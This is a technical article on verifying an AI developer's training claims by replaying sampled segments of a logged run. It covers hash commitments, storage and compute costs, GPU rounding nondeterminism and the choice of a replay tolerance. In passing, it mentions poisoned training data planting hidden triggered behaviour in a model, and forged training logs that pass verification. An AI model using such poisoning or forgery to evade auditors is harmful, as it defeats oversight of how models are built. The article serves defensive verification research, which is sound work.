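# Verifying AI training by re-running a sample of its steps: the assumptions of reproducibility and representativeness

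## How a training run is checked by repeating part of it

Partial re-running checks a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer keeps a detailed log of the training run. An outside party, the verifier, picks a few stretches of the run, repeats the computation from the log and compares the results with those the developer recorded. If they match, the verifier takes this as evidence that the account of the whole run is accurate, including the much larger part it did not repeat.

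That conclusion rests on two assumptions. Reproducibility is the assumption that repeating an honest piece of training on other hardware and software gives nearly the same result. Representativeness is the assumption that if the checked pieces are valid, the unchecked ones are too. The names come from *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a critique of the best-known protocol of this kind.

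Proposals for such checks address different concerns. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is written for companies that pay a cloud provider to adapt a model and cannot see whether the provider skipped work or planted a hidden behaviour. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with scientific claims. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers governments that set rules for large training runs. In Shavit's scheme, chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, and the developer keeps enough information to prove to inspectors which run the snapshots came from. For treaties between states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that partial re-running can verify practically all properties of a run, such as architecture, hyperparameters and data, because the operator gives the entire record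 to a data center that both sides trust.

### One step of training, and the state it needs

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small gradient steps. For each step the trainer's machines take a batch of examples, measure the network's average error on them (the loss) and compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

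Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ)

Here Wₜ is the weights before the step, Bₜ is the batch, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. An epoch is one pass through the training data. With S steps per epoch and E epochs, the run has T = E × S steps.

The formula does not refer to anything that happened before step t. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) expresses this by treating training as a Markov process, in which, given the present state, the future of the run does not depend on its past. A verifier can therefore start in the middle of a run, as long as the log holds a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the complete state at that point.

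The weights are only part of that state. Most optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, also store information from earlier steps. The popular optimizer Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, so a replay that started with the right weights but empty averages would take a different step. Training also uses random numbers, for instance to flip and crop images or to switch off parts of the network temporarily, so a checkpoint needs the state of the random-number generator unless the verifier can derive it from the original seed and the step count. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) estimates that storing the optimizer's information doubles the size of a checkpoint, but for Adam, which keeps two averages per weight, the size is closer to triple.

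Inspecting the finished model would be much simpler, but Berghoff, who works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that in general nobody can work back from the state of a network to what happened during its training. Someone who slips manipulated examples into the training data can produce a model that behaves normally except on specially prepared inputs, and later tests will very probably miss those inputs because there are so many possible ones. A trainer can also easily invent a history for a given set of weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that the trainer could simply declare that the run began at the finished weights.

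Repeating the entire run would be too expensive and would not reproduce the same weights. Choi and colleagues observe that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers combined. The weights would differ because small numerical differences between executions build up over thousands of steps. When Jia and colleagues repeated complete runs of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and batches, the results were almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The weights stay close over short stretches, so the method works when it repeats training from one checkpoint to the next.

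### Fixing the log before the verifier chooses

The trainer has to commit to the log, using a hash, before learning which steps the verifier will repeat. Otherwise, it could correct only the entries for those steps and leave the rest as they were.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. By publishing a file's hash, the trainer therefore commits to its contents without revealing them, and anyone who receives the file later can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

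A log may hold thousands of checkpoints, but the verifier wants to see only a handful. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, lets the trainer commit to every checkpoint with one short hash. The trainer hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To open a checkpoint later, the trainer sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The verifier recomputes the hashes up the tree and checks that the last one matches the published root. For a log of 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten neighbouring hashes.

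The verifier draws its sample only after the trainer has made its commitment. Su and colleagues have the trainer commit the whole run before any randomness for the audit becomes public. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the randomness from something that does not yet exist when the trainer commits, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. They would have the trainer commit one epoch at a time, so that it can delete the checkpoints outside the sample as it goes. This saves a lot of storage, but it lets the trainer see the draws while it is still training. Once a fixed number of draws has been made, the trainer knows that nothing further will be checked. Their guarantee holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed the entire run. To fix this, they propose deciding independently whether to check each segment, with the same probability throughout, so that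 past draws give no information about future ones.

The idea of sampling training steps predates proof-of-learning. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) selected training iterations at random, but the server supplied a cryptographic proof for each one and the client did not repeat any. The closest forerunner is Berghoff's proposal of May 2020, which has the checkpoints, the hash tree with a digitally signed root, and a verifier who chooses some of the transitions between checkpoints and recomputes them. In October 2020, *GOAT* described a scheme where a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, supplies the randomness for each step to an untrusted graphics chip and rechecks randomly chosen steps.

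### The proof-of-learning protocol

Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning in March 2021. They wanted a procedure that leaves the training algorithm unchanged and requires only extra logging from the trainer.

During the run, the trainer saves the weights every k steps. It also records a smaller amount of data at every step: the indices of the examples in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the current settings, such as the learning rate and the choice of optimizer. The k steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment, so a run of T steps has N = T/k segments. Shavit, as well as Choi and colleagues, call nearly the same set of records a training transcript.

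When the run is over, the trainer encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it with its own private key. It then time-stamps the signature or publishes it in a public ledger. After that, the trainer cannot substitute another log undetected. The hashes of the examples let trainers with private data withhold the examples until the verifier asks for particular batches. Without the hashes, a dishonest trainer could wait for the request and then look for data that fit the log.

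The verifier checks the signature first, then the starting weights. Standard recipes draw each layer's weights from a known distribution, usually normal or uniform. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from a claimed distribution, can therefore expose weights that have already been trained. Jia and colleagues examined two image classifiers and found that at least one layer failed the test after seven steps on average in one and after a single step in the other, when both models were still barely better than guessing. The test cannot show that the trainer picked the random numbers blindly, so Choi and colleagues propose having the trainer commit in advance to the random seed behind the starting weights and the order of the data. If a run starts from an existing model, as much training now does, that model needs its own verified log, as does each earlier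 model it was built from, back to a random start.

The verifier then replays some of the logged segments. In the 2021 protocol, the verifier picks the segments with the largest change in weights in each epoch, while Berghoff and the 2026 systems choose segments at random. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint Wₜ, confirms that the examples match their hashes, and runs the k logged steps to get weights W′ₜ₊ₖ. The replay error is the distance, for instance Euclidean, between W′ₜ₊ₖ and the logged Wₜ₊ₖ. The segment is valid if this error is no larger than δ, a tolerance the verifier sets beforehand. The verifier rejects the log if the error for any replayed segment exceeds δ.

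The tolerance is the main departure from Berghoff's design. He treated training as deterministic, so the verifier's recomputed weights had to hash to the value in the tree. But a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the hash completely, so an honest trainer whose machine differed from the verifier's would fail. Jia and colleagues left Merkle trees out of their protocol for this reason. Su and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both reintroduce them, using the hash to confirm that a checkpoint is the one the trainer committed to. They measure how close the replay came with a separate numerical comparison that allows small differences.

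### What the check costs

The trainer mainly needs storage. It saves a checkpoint every k steps of a T-step run, so the log takes up (T/k) × the size of one checkpoint, and doubling k halves the storage needed. The verifier mainly needs computing power, because it re-runs k steps for each segment it checks.

In their 2021 experiments, Jia and colleagues trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps in total. If the trainer saves a checkpoint after every step (k = 1) and the verifier checks five steps per epoch, the verifier repeats 5 × 200 = 1,000 steps, about 1.3% of the run. The smaller of their two networks has roughly 270,000 weights, so each checkpoint takes about 1.1 megabytes at four bytes per weight, excluding optimizer state. The table shows what different values of k would mean for this network if the verifier can repeat up to 1,000 steps.

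| Steps per segment (k) | Checkpoints in the log | Storage, weights only | Whole segments that 1,000 steps cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 1,000 |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 100 |
| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 10 |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 0.22 GB | 2 |

Many trainers already save a checkpoint every epoch, so the last row requires no extra checkpoints from them. But the verifier then checks the run in only two places. Numerical differences also have more steps to grow in longer segments, so δ must be larger.

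Repeating steps also discloses training data to the verifier, and the share disclosed can be surprisingly large. Each epoch passes through all the data in a fresh order, so the five batches checked in each of 200 epochs are a new sample of the dataset every time. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of examples the verifier receives as 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ, where Q is the number of segments checked per epoch. By this formula, repeating 1.3% of the steps in this example exposes about 92% of the dataset. Checking only a small sample of steps therefore does not protect private data in a run with many epochs. In a run that passes through its data only once, repeating 1.3% of the steps exposes 1.3% of the data.

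Recent systems have reduced the computing and storage that verification needs. Su and colleagues lengthened the segments from one step to 2,000 on Qwen3, an openly available language model, and cut the stored evidence by a factor of 1,996. In that setting, the whole system used 14.3% more computing than training without verification. Nguyen and colleagues replayed ten 50-step segments from a network of 300,000 weights in 0.38 seconds, while training the network took 24.8 seconds. Their epoch-by-epoch commitments reduced checkpoint storage from 2,312 to 140 megabytes. Their full procedure still requires 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing from the verifier as one retraining, because the verifier also trains its own model to calibrate δ and a statistical screen.

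*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the re-running happens on the trainer's machines. A program there takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a few updates at random, and the verifier checks only the resulting chain of records. In tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, training at the largest size took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times the memory. The practical version depends on the trainer being unable to tamper with the program.

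### Correct training and first ownership

This kind of verification can show that the trainer carried out the training as claimed, or show who trained a model first. The early literature pursued both goals together.

Proof-of-learning grew out of the second. In *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a plain-language account of their work, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues compare a model to a car, which you own because you spent resources to get it. A thief who copied the finished weights has not spent those resources and should be unable to produce a matching log with less computation than training took. Fang and colleagues call this goal establishing precedence and separate it from verifying that the updates in a log are valid. Precedence needs its own assumption, that knowing the final weights does not let someone construct a valid history with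 little computation. They trace the difficulty of proving this to open problems in learning theory. They also produced forged logs that passed the 2021 check, using a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed.

When the verifier is a regulator or a paying client, nobody disputes who trained the model. The suspect is the trainer, who has the real training history and may be willing to use more computing power to fake one than the run itself took. Choi and colleagues therefore require protection against any feasible adversary, whereas proof-of-learning was designed to protect only against those who use less computing power than the honest trainer. What follows concerns this first goal, correct training. Berghoff stresses that even after confirming that the trainer used the data in the log, the verifier still doesn't know whether those data were harmless.

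### From a few matching replays to the whole run

Laid out in order, the reasoning from a successful check to a verdict on the run goes as follows.

1. The trainer committed to the log before it could know the sample. The log starts from acceptable weights and ends at the delivered model, and each segment begins where the one before it ended. (Nguyen and colleagues note that their protocol does not yet enforce this continuity, though comparing the committed hashes would suffice.)
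2. The verifier replayed n of the N segments, and every replay error was within δ.
3. So the trainer computed those n segments as logged. Reproducibility enters here, since a match rules out a different computation only if honest replays come so close to the log that the verifier can keep δ small.
4. So the trainer computed all N segments as logged. Representativeness enters here, since n valid segments vouch for the remaining N − n only if an invalid segment anywhere in the run would mean an invalid one in the sample.

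## Why the same gradient step gives different numbers on different machines

An honest replay often gives results slightly different from those in the log, even when the verifier starts from the right checkpoint, uses the right batches and copies every setting. Computers round most results, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most training do not always add the same numbers in the same order, so the rounding differs.

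Some of the variation in training is deliberate. The starting weights are random, the data is shuffled, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. The verifier can repeat all of these choices from the logged seed, but the log has to cover every input. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that one language model's standard prompt contained the current date. When the tests ran over two days, the change of date alone produced differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts, which looked just like a hardware effect.

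A seed does not control rounding. Even with a fixed seed, gradients can differ slightly from run to run, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*. This variation takes three forms: a step's result may differ between runs on the same machine, repeat exactly on that machine but differ on another type of GPU, or change after a software update on the same hardware.

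In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained with the same seed and software version and with the software's deterministic settings switched on, but the results still diverged across three types of NVIDIA GPU. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used a compiler that fixes the order of all operations, and fifteen healthy servers from a cloud provider produced results that were identical to the last bit. Ordinary variation therefore comes from differences in the fixed rules that working chips follow or in the order of operations, not from physical noise.

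### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. It has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Between roughly 67 million and 134 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 should give 100,000,001, but FP32 has no such number, so the computer rounds back to 100,000,000. Hence:

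(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Both answers follow IEEE 754, the standard that specifies how a computer must round each operation. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so the way the terms are grouped can affect the total. In Thinking Machines' September 2025 analysis, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

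Much of today's training uses shorter formats, which are faster and need less memory but round more coarsely. The table gives each format's gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1.

| Format | Total bits | Stored fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 3 | 0.125 |

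Software commonly stores weights and intermediate results in BF16 but adds up products in FP32, then rounds the total back to BF16. This last rounding usually erases a tiny difference between two machines, but occasionally it makes the difference much larger. For example, the halfway point between 1 and the next BF16 number is 1.00390625. If one GPU gets 1.0039061 and another gets 1.0039064, the first result rounds down to 1 and the second rounds up to 1.0078, which makes the gap about 30,000 times larger.

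Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that higher precision reduces variation but cannot guarantee identical results, because no floating-point format represents every real number exactly.

### Processors that finish in a different order

A large GPU has more than a hundred processors working in parallel. To add up a long list of numbers, the software can give each processor part of the list and then combine the partial sums. A fast way to combine them is atomic addition, where each processor adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that every partial sum is included, but the order of addition depends on which processor finishes first. Two runs on one machine can therefore give different totals. The timing also varies between GPU types, partly because, as Srivastava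 and colleagues explain, their memory caches differ in size and speed.

Thinking Machines showed that the forward pass of a typical language model, which computes the output from the input, contains no atomic additions. Atomic additions therefore do not cause the inconsistent answers of chatbots, though many people had blamed them. Multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gave the same bits every time.

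Training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradient, and atomic additions do matter there. Language models usually compute attention, the step that relates each word to the others, with FlashAttention. Its backward pass divides the text among processors, several of which contribute to the same entries of the gradient, and by default it adds their contributions atomically. For *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten identical backward passes on NVIDIA H800 GPUs with random BF16 inputs. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every position could attend to every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when each position could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. With a fixed order of addition, the deviation was zero in both cases.

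*TurboPairFormer* (2026), a paper on training protein-folding models, states that sums across processors in general repeat exactly only if the order of addition is fixed or the arithmetic is of a special form in which order has no effect. Trainers can usually switch on a fixed order, which slows training, but they need to check that it has taken effect. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode with a warn-only option. With that option on, its fast attention programs print one warning and then continue non-deterministically. A log that records only that the mode was on could therefore mislead a verifier.

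### Dividing up a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a gradient step is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. A kernel, a GPU program for one operation, divides the result into tiles and assigns each tile to a processor. A 1,024 × 1,024 result divided into 128 × 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy all the processors of a large GPU. The kernel may then also split each sum among two or more processors, a technique called split-K, which changes how the additions are grouped.

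The fastest way to divide the sum depends on how many processors the GPU has and how they work, so different GPU types often add in different orders. If the kernel combines the partial sums atomically, the result can also vary between runs on one machine. Qiang and colleagues point out that training on large batches normally produces enough tiles without split-K, so trainers can turn it off with little loss of speed. Split-K matters more when a model answers a few short requests.

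Cooper and colleagues computed seven matrix products in FP32 on three types of NVIDIA GPU (an A100, an L40S and an H100), using the same inputs, the same software and NVIDIA's standard library. The A100 and the L40S disagreed on all seven. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the entries differed, and the largest difference ranged from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the scale of the output. The H100 sometimes matched one of the other two, which they attribute to luck because both GPUs happened to use the same kernel. The experiment was designed for inference (running a finished model), but training also relies on matrix products.

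Some libraries choose kernels by built-in rules, while others use autotuning, which times several candidates on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search on all three GPUs, it picked the same configuration for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine shapes, because two candidates were almost equally fast and small timing differences changed which one measured faster. Autotuning can therefore cause variation on one machine as well as between GPU types, even when every kernel it might choose is deterministic. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a paper on image generators, lists autotuning and atomic operations as sources of variation that training frameworks add.

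### Matrix units that keep different digits

Even the same kernel can give different results on two types of GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs multiply matrices with special circuits called Tensor Cores, and NVIDIA has not published all the details of how these circuits add. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out the rules by feeding in chosen numbers. In one test, two products cancelled exactly and a third was very small. They shrank the third until it vanished from the result, which showed how many digits the circuit keeps.

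For FP16 inputs, GPUs of the Ampere generation, such as the A100, add sixteen products to the running total in two successive groups of eight, keeping 24 binary digits. The newer Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds all sixteen at once and keeps 25. Both cut off any further digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Software that imitates these rules matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random matrix products, so this description is very likely right.

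Suppose, for example, that the first product is 1, the second is −1, the ninth is 2⁻²⁸, and the rest are zero. On Ampere, the first two cancel in the first stage, and the second stage returns 2⁻²⁸, the correct answer. On Hopper, the circuit aligns all the products to the largest one. The digit for 2⁻²⁸ falls outside the 25 digits the circuit keeps, so the answer is 0. This difference is fixed in the hardware, so it appears only between machine types, and no setting for the order of additions between processors can remove it.

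Choosing FP32 does not necessarily avoid these circuits. Modern NVIDIA GPUs usually carry out FP32 matrix products in the TF32 format, which first rounds the inputs to ten fraction bits. Cooper and colleagues found that the PyTorch setting that turns TF32 off has no effect on kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programs. In Triton, the programmer must turn it off for each operation. The GPU's general-purpose units do follow IEEE 754 exactly, so kernels that use them can be written to give the same results on different GPU types. Cooper and colleagues do this for inference, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does it for training too, though such kernels run somewhat slower.

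### Compilers and library versions

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the chip, and there are often several correct translations. For example, a chip can compute a multiplication followed by an addition by rounding after each operation, or by using a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once. With three significant decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.61 leaves 0. The fused instruction subtracts 5.61 from the unrounded 5.6088 and returns −0.0012. A new compiler version that fuses one more multiplication and addition can therefore change the results on the same GPU.

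A new library version may also contain different kernels or different rules for choosing them. *Determinism and reproducibility*, part of AMD's GPU training documentation, warns that new versions of AMD's software can change the numbers even when everything else stays the same. PyTorch has several implementations of attention and does not guarantee that their results match bit for bit. This kind of variation is the easiest for a verifier to avoid, as long as the log lists every version and the old software still runs on the verifier's hardware.

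### Many GPUs and the size of the batch

Large models do not fit on one GPU, and trainers spread the work across GPUs in several ways. In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and computes gradients for its share of the batch, and the GPUs then add their gradients together. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, while in pipeline parallelism each holds different layers.

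*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains why the number of GPUs matters in tensor parallelism. In some layers, each GPU computes its own part of the output, and the software joins the parts without adding them. Other layers split each sum across the GPUs, so the number of GPUs changes how the terms are grouped. With two GPUs, the sum of eight products a to h is computed as (a + b + c + d) + (e + f + g + h). With four, the partial sums are (a + b), (c + d), (e + f) and (g + h). The order in which results are added across GPUs may also vary, so the total may not be repeatable even with a fixed number of GPUs.

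Zhang and colleagues found that pipeline parallelism doesn't change the numbers in inference, because it only passes results from one layer to the next. For training, AMD advises keeping all three arrangements and the number of GPUs fixed. This seriously constrains a verifier who wants to repeat a few segments of a run on far fewer GPUs than the trainer used.

Batch size can affect the result even on a single GPU. Mathematically, the result for one example should not depend on how many others the GPU processes with it, but a kernel may divide its sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. The training log includes the batch, so the verifier can use the same one. But if the verifier's GPUs have less memory, it may have to process the batch in smaller portions, which changes the order of additions.

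### Measurements on generated text

Much of the recent evidence comes from inference. Thinking Machines asked the language model Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times, with a setting that always selects the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The server was grouping requests into batches of different sizes. When Thinking Machines used kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

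Zhang and colleagues ran models on mathematics problems in twelve configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes, and kept the random seeds fixed. On one set of problems, Qwen3-8B gave twelve different answers per problem on average, one for each configuration. Using kernels whose results don't depend on batch size reduced the average to 7.87.

Cooper and colleagues compared three GPU types, using three models of 3 to 8 billion weights and four sets of mathematics and science questions. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the questions produced different text on at least two of the GPU types, with a median of about 85%. Computing in FP32 reduced that share to at most 0.51%.

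These percentages are a poor guide to the size of the error in a gradient step. A language model chooses one token at a time, and when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one it chooses. Every later token then depends on the changed text. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of positions were close enough to a tie for typical BF16 differences to matter, which is enough to affect a long answer. In most models, a gradient step on a fixed batch involves no such choice, so small differences stay small within the step, though they can build up over many steps.

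In mixture-of-experts models, rounding differences can change more than the last digits of a result. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router chooses, as Zhang and colleagues note. The gradient for that token then updates one expert's weights on the trainer's machine and a different expert's weights on the verifier's. Low precision makes such switches more likely because it increases the rounding differences in the scores.

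Reinforcement learning also brings the problems of inference into training. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and the trainer updates the weights with the results. A verifier who regenerates the answers may get different text and so different training data. Replaying the step with the logged answers avoids this but does not check that the model produced them.

### Silent hardware faults

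Defective hardware can also produce a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Unlike ordinary rounding differences, it affects individual machines and often comes and goes. Ma and colleagues report that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two while training Gemini.

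To measure the effect, Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy server. After every step, they copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty one, so each comparison covered a single step. The largest gradient error was 5.1% of the gradient's size on the worst server and about 10⁻¹⁵ on the mildest. In a separate run without the copying, one server produced no difference for 450 steps and then began to drift. During these runs, the training loss stayed nearly identical to the healthy server's, so watching the loss would not have revealed the faults.

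Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also observe that corruption can look like harmless numerical noise. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that an error's immediate size is a poor guide to the damage, since some large errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates. Altenbernd and colleagues were able to limit the harm in models of up to 1.3 billion weights by watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step.

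A fault on the verifier's own machine is easier to handle, because the verifier can repeat the segment on another machine. If the fault occurred on the trainer's machine, the log contains a wrong result that no fault-free machine will reproduce. A large enough fault makes an honest trainer's segment fail the check, just as a false entry would.

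## How large an error the verifier must accept

Even when the trainer is honest, a replay rarely matches the log exactly, so the verifier has to choose a tolerance δ, the largest error it will accept. If δ is smaller than ordinary numerical noise, honest trainers fail the check. If δ is much larger than that noise, a step the trainer didn't compute as logged may pass.

### The assumption in symbols

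Fang and colleagues state reproducibility for single steps. Take any honest run with weights W₁, …, W_T. At step t the verifier starts from the logged weights Wₜ and applies the same update rule U to the same batch Dₜ with the same settings Mₜ. The assumption is that one bound δ exists such that

‖Wₜ₊₁ − U(Wₜ, Dₜ, Mₜ)‖ ≤ δ for every step t.

The double bars stand for a distance, usually the Euclidean one, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all weights.

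The same δ applies to every step, so it must be at least as large as the replay error of the noisiest honest step. Any finite run has a largest replay error, so the assumption that a bound exists adds little without the further condition, which Fang and colleagues write as δ ≪ 1, that the bound is small. How small it needs to be depends on the size of the weights and on how close the result of a wrongly computed step would be to the log. The formula also doesn't specify the hardware, so δ has to cover any hardware that the trainer and the verifier may use.

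### Exact, close or merely similar

A verifier could instead demand bit-for-bit equality (δ = 0). Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that Baluta and colleagues defend this standard because they argue that training is deterministic given the original seeds, software and hardware, so any error points to foul play. Suliman and colleagues accept that high-stakes uses such as medical models may need exact equality, but consider it unrealistic as a general rule because the verifier often lacks the original hardware. The kernels of Arun and colleagues avoid this problem by producing identical bits on different hardware.

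Statistical similarity is a much weaker standard. The verifier compares summary figures, such as the average size of the gradients, with those from a separate honest run, which can start from different weights and end with a completely different model. Nguyen and colleagues use this comparison as a first screen, but it could not distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, so they also replay segments.

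Proof-of-learning, with its tolerance δ, lies between the two.

### The measurements of 2021

Jia and colleagues measured replay errors on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each run lasted 78,000 steps. The replays used the same starting weights, batches and settings as the original runs.

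A raw distance between two sets of weights means little by itself, so they divided it by a reference distance. The reference is the average distance between two models they trained independently, with the same design and training data but different starting weights and batches. An error of 0 is an exact match, and an error near 1 means the replay ended about as far from the log as an independently trained model would. The table gives the largest errors they found, using Euclidean distance.

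| Network | Reference distance | Error after one step | Error after the full run | Full run with deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 71.4 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.2 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |

A usable δ has to be above the honest error and well below 1. That leaves plenty of room after one step but almost none after a full run, which is the argument for checking short segments. With a checkpoint every epoch (390 steps), the error was still well below that of a full replay. For ResNet-20, it was even lower than the 0.569 from a full replay with deterministic operations.

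The one-step errors have a spread as large as their average, so they give only an order of magnitude. The upper limit of 1 is also very loose, since a single step moves the weights only a tiny fraction of the way to an unrelated model. Fang and colleagues criticise an earlier test whose δ of 0.1 allows the model to differ by 10% after a segment of only 100 steps.

PyTorch's deterministic operations cut the full-run error by about 40% for ResNet-20 but did not reduce it for ResNet-50. Jia and colleagues suspect the operations did not remove the main source of noise in the larger network. The operations also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. These results apply to the software of the time, but in 2024 Suliman and colleagues got zero error between runs on the same hardware and software by switching on the deterministic mode of TensorFlow, another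 training framework.

Jia and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method is robust to variation from hardware and software, and one of their design goals is for verification to succeed even when the verifier uses different hardware. But they name no GPU model and report no experiment in which one type of GPU replayed a log from another. Their measurements show that repeated executions differ, but not how much results would differ between two GPU types.

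### Replaying on another type of GPU

Suliman and colleagues ran that experiment on four small networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. They logged every step, replayed each one ten times and recorded the largest Euclidean distance from the log. These are raw distances, unlike the 2021 figures.

On the original GPU, with 32-bit arithmetic, no error exceeded about 10⁻⁶. Changing the batch size from 50 to 2,000 altered the errors by at most a factor of ten. Larger networks did not have larger errors. A language model with 660,000 weights had larger errors than an image classifier with 5.7 million. Precision mattered far more than batch size or network size. For LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the error rose from about 10⁻⁸ to as much as 10⁻⁵ when training partly used BF16. The largest reported BF16 error was 6 × 10⁻⁴, for the image classifier.

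They then replayed LeNet logs from an NVIDIA RTX 4090 on a Tesla V100, and the other way round.

| Setting | Replay on the same GPU type | Replay on the other GPU type |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mode | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic mode | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic mode removed the error within each GPU type but made the error between types ten times larger. Suliman and colleagues do not try to explain the size of the errors, because NVIDIA's software is closed-source.

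A verifier that tests only its own machine can therefore badly misjudge δ. With an RTX 4090 in ordinary mode, it would measure errors of 10⁻⁸ and might set δ to that value, but an honest log from a V100 would have errors ten times as large. In deterministic mode, its own replays would show no error, so it might set δ to zero and reject honest trainers who used a V100.

### Noise that changes during training

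A single δ for the whole run makes most sense if the noise is equally strong throughout. Jia and colleagues build this into their model of training, where each step adds a random error zₜ:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ) + zₜ

They assume that these errors are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every zₜ comes from the same probability distribution and does not depend on the others.

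From this they derive a theorem about entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A quantity with two equally likely values has one bit of entropy, and one with 2ʰ equally likely values has h bits. If you know the present weights, the batch and the settings, the noise is the only thing you don't know about the next weights. Each step therefore adds the same amount of entropy, H(z), and for a given starting point W₀ the whole run has

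H(W₁, …, W_T | W₀) = T · H(z).

Entropy grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible training paths grows exponentially. If the noise at each step had only two equally likely values, ten steps would allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and 78,000 steps would allow 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰. Jia and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect to reproduce a long run exactly, which is their theoretical reason for replaying training from one checkpoint to the next.

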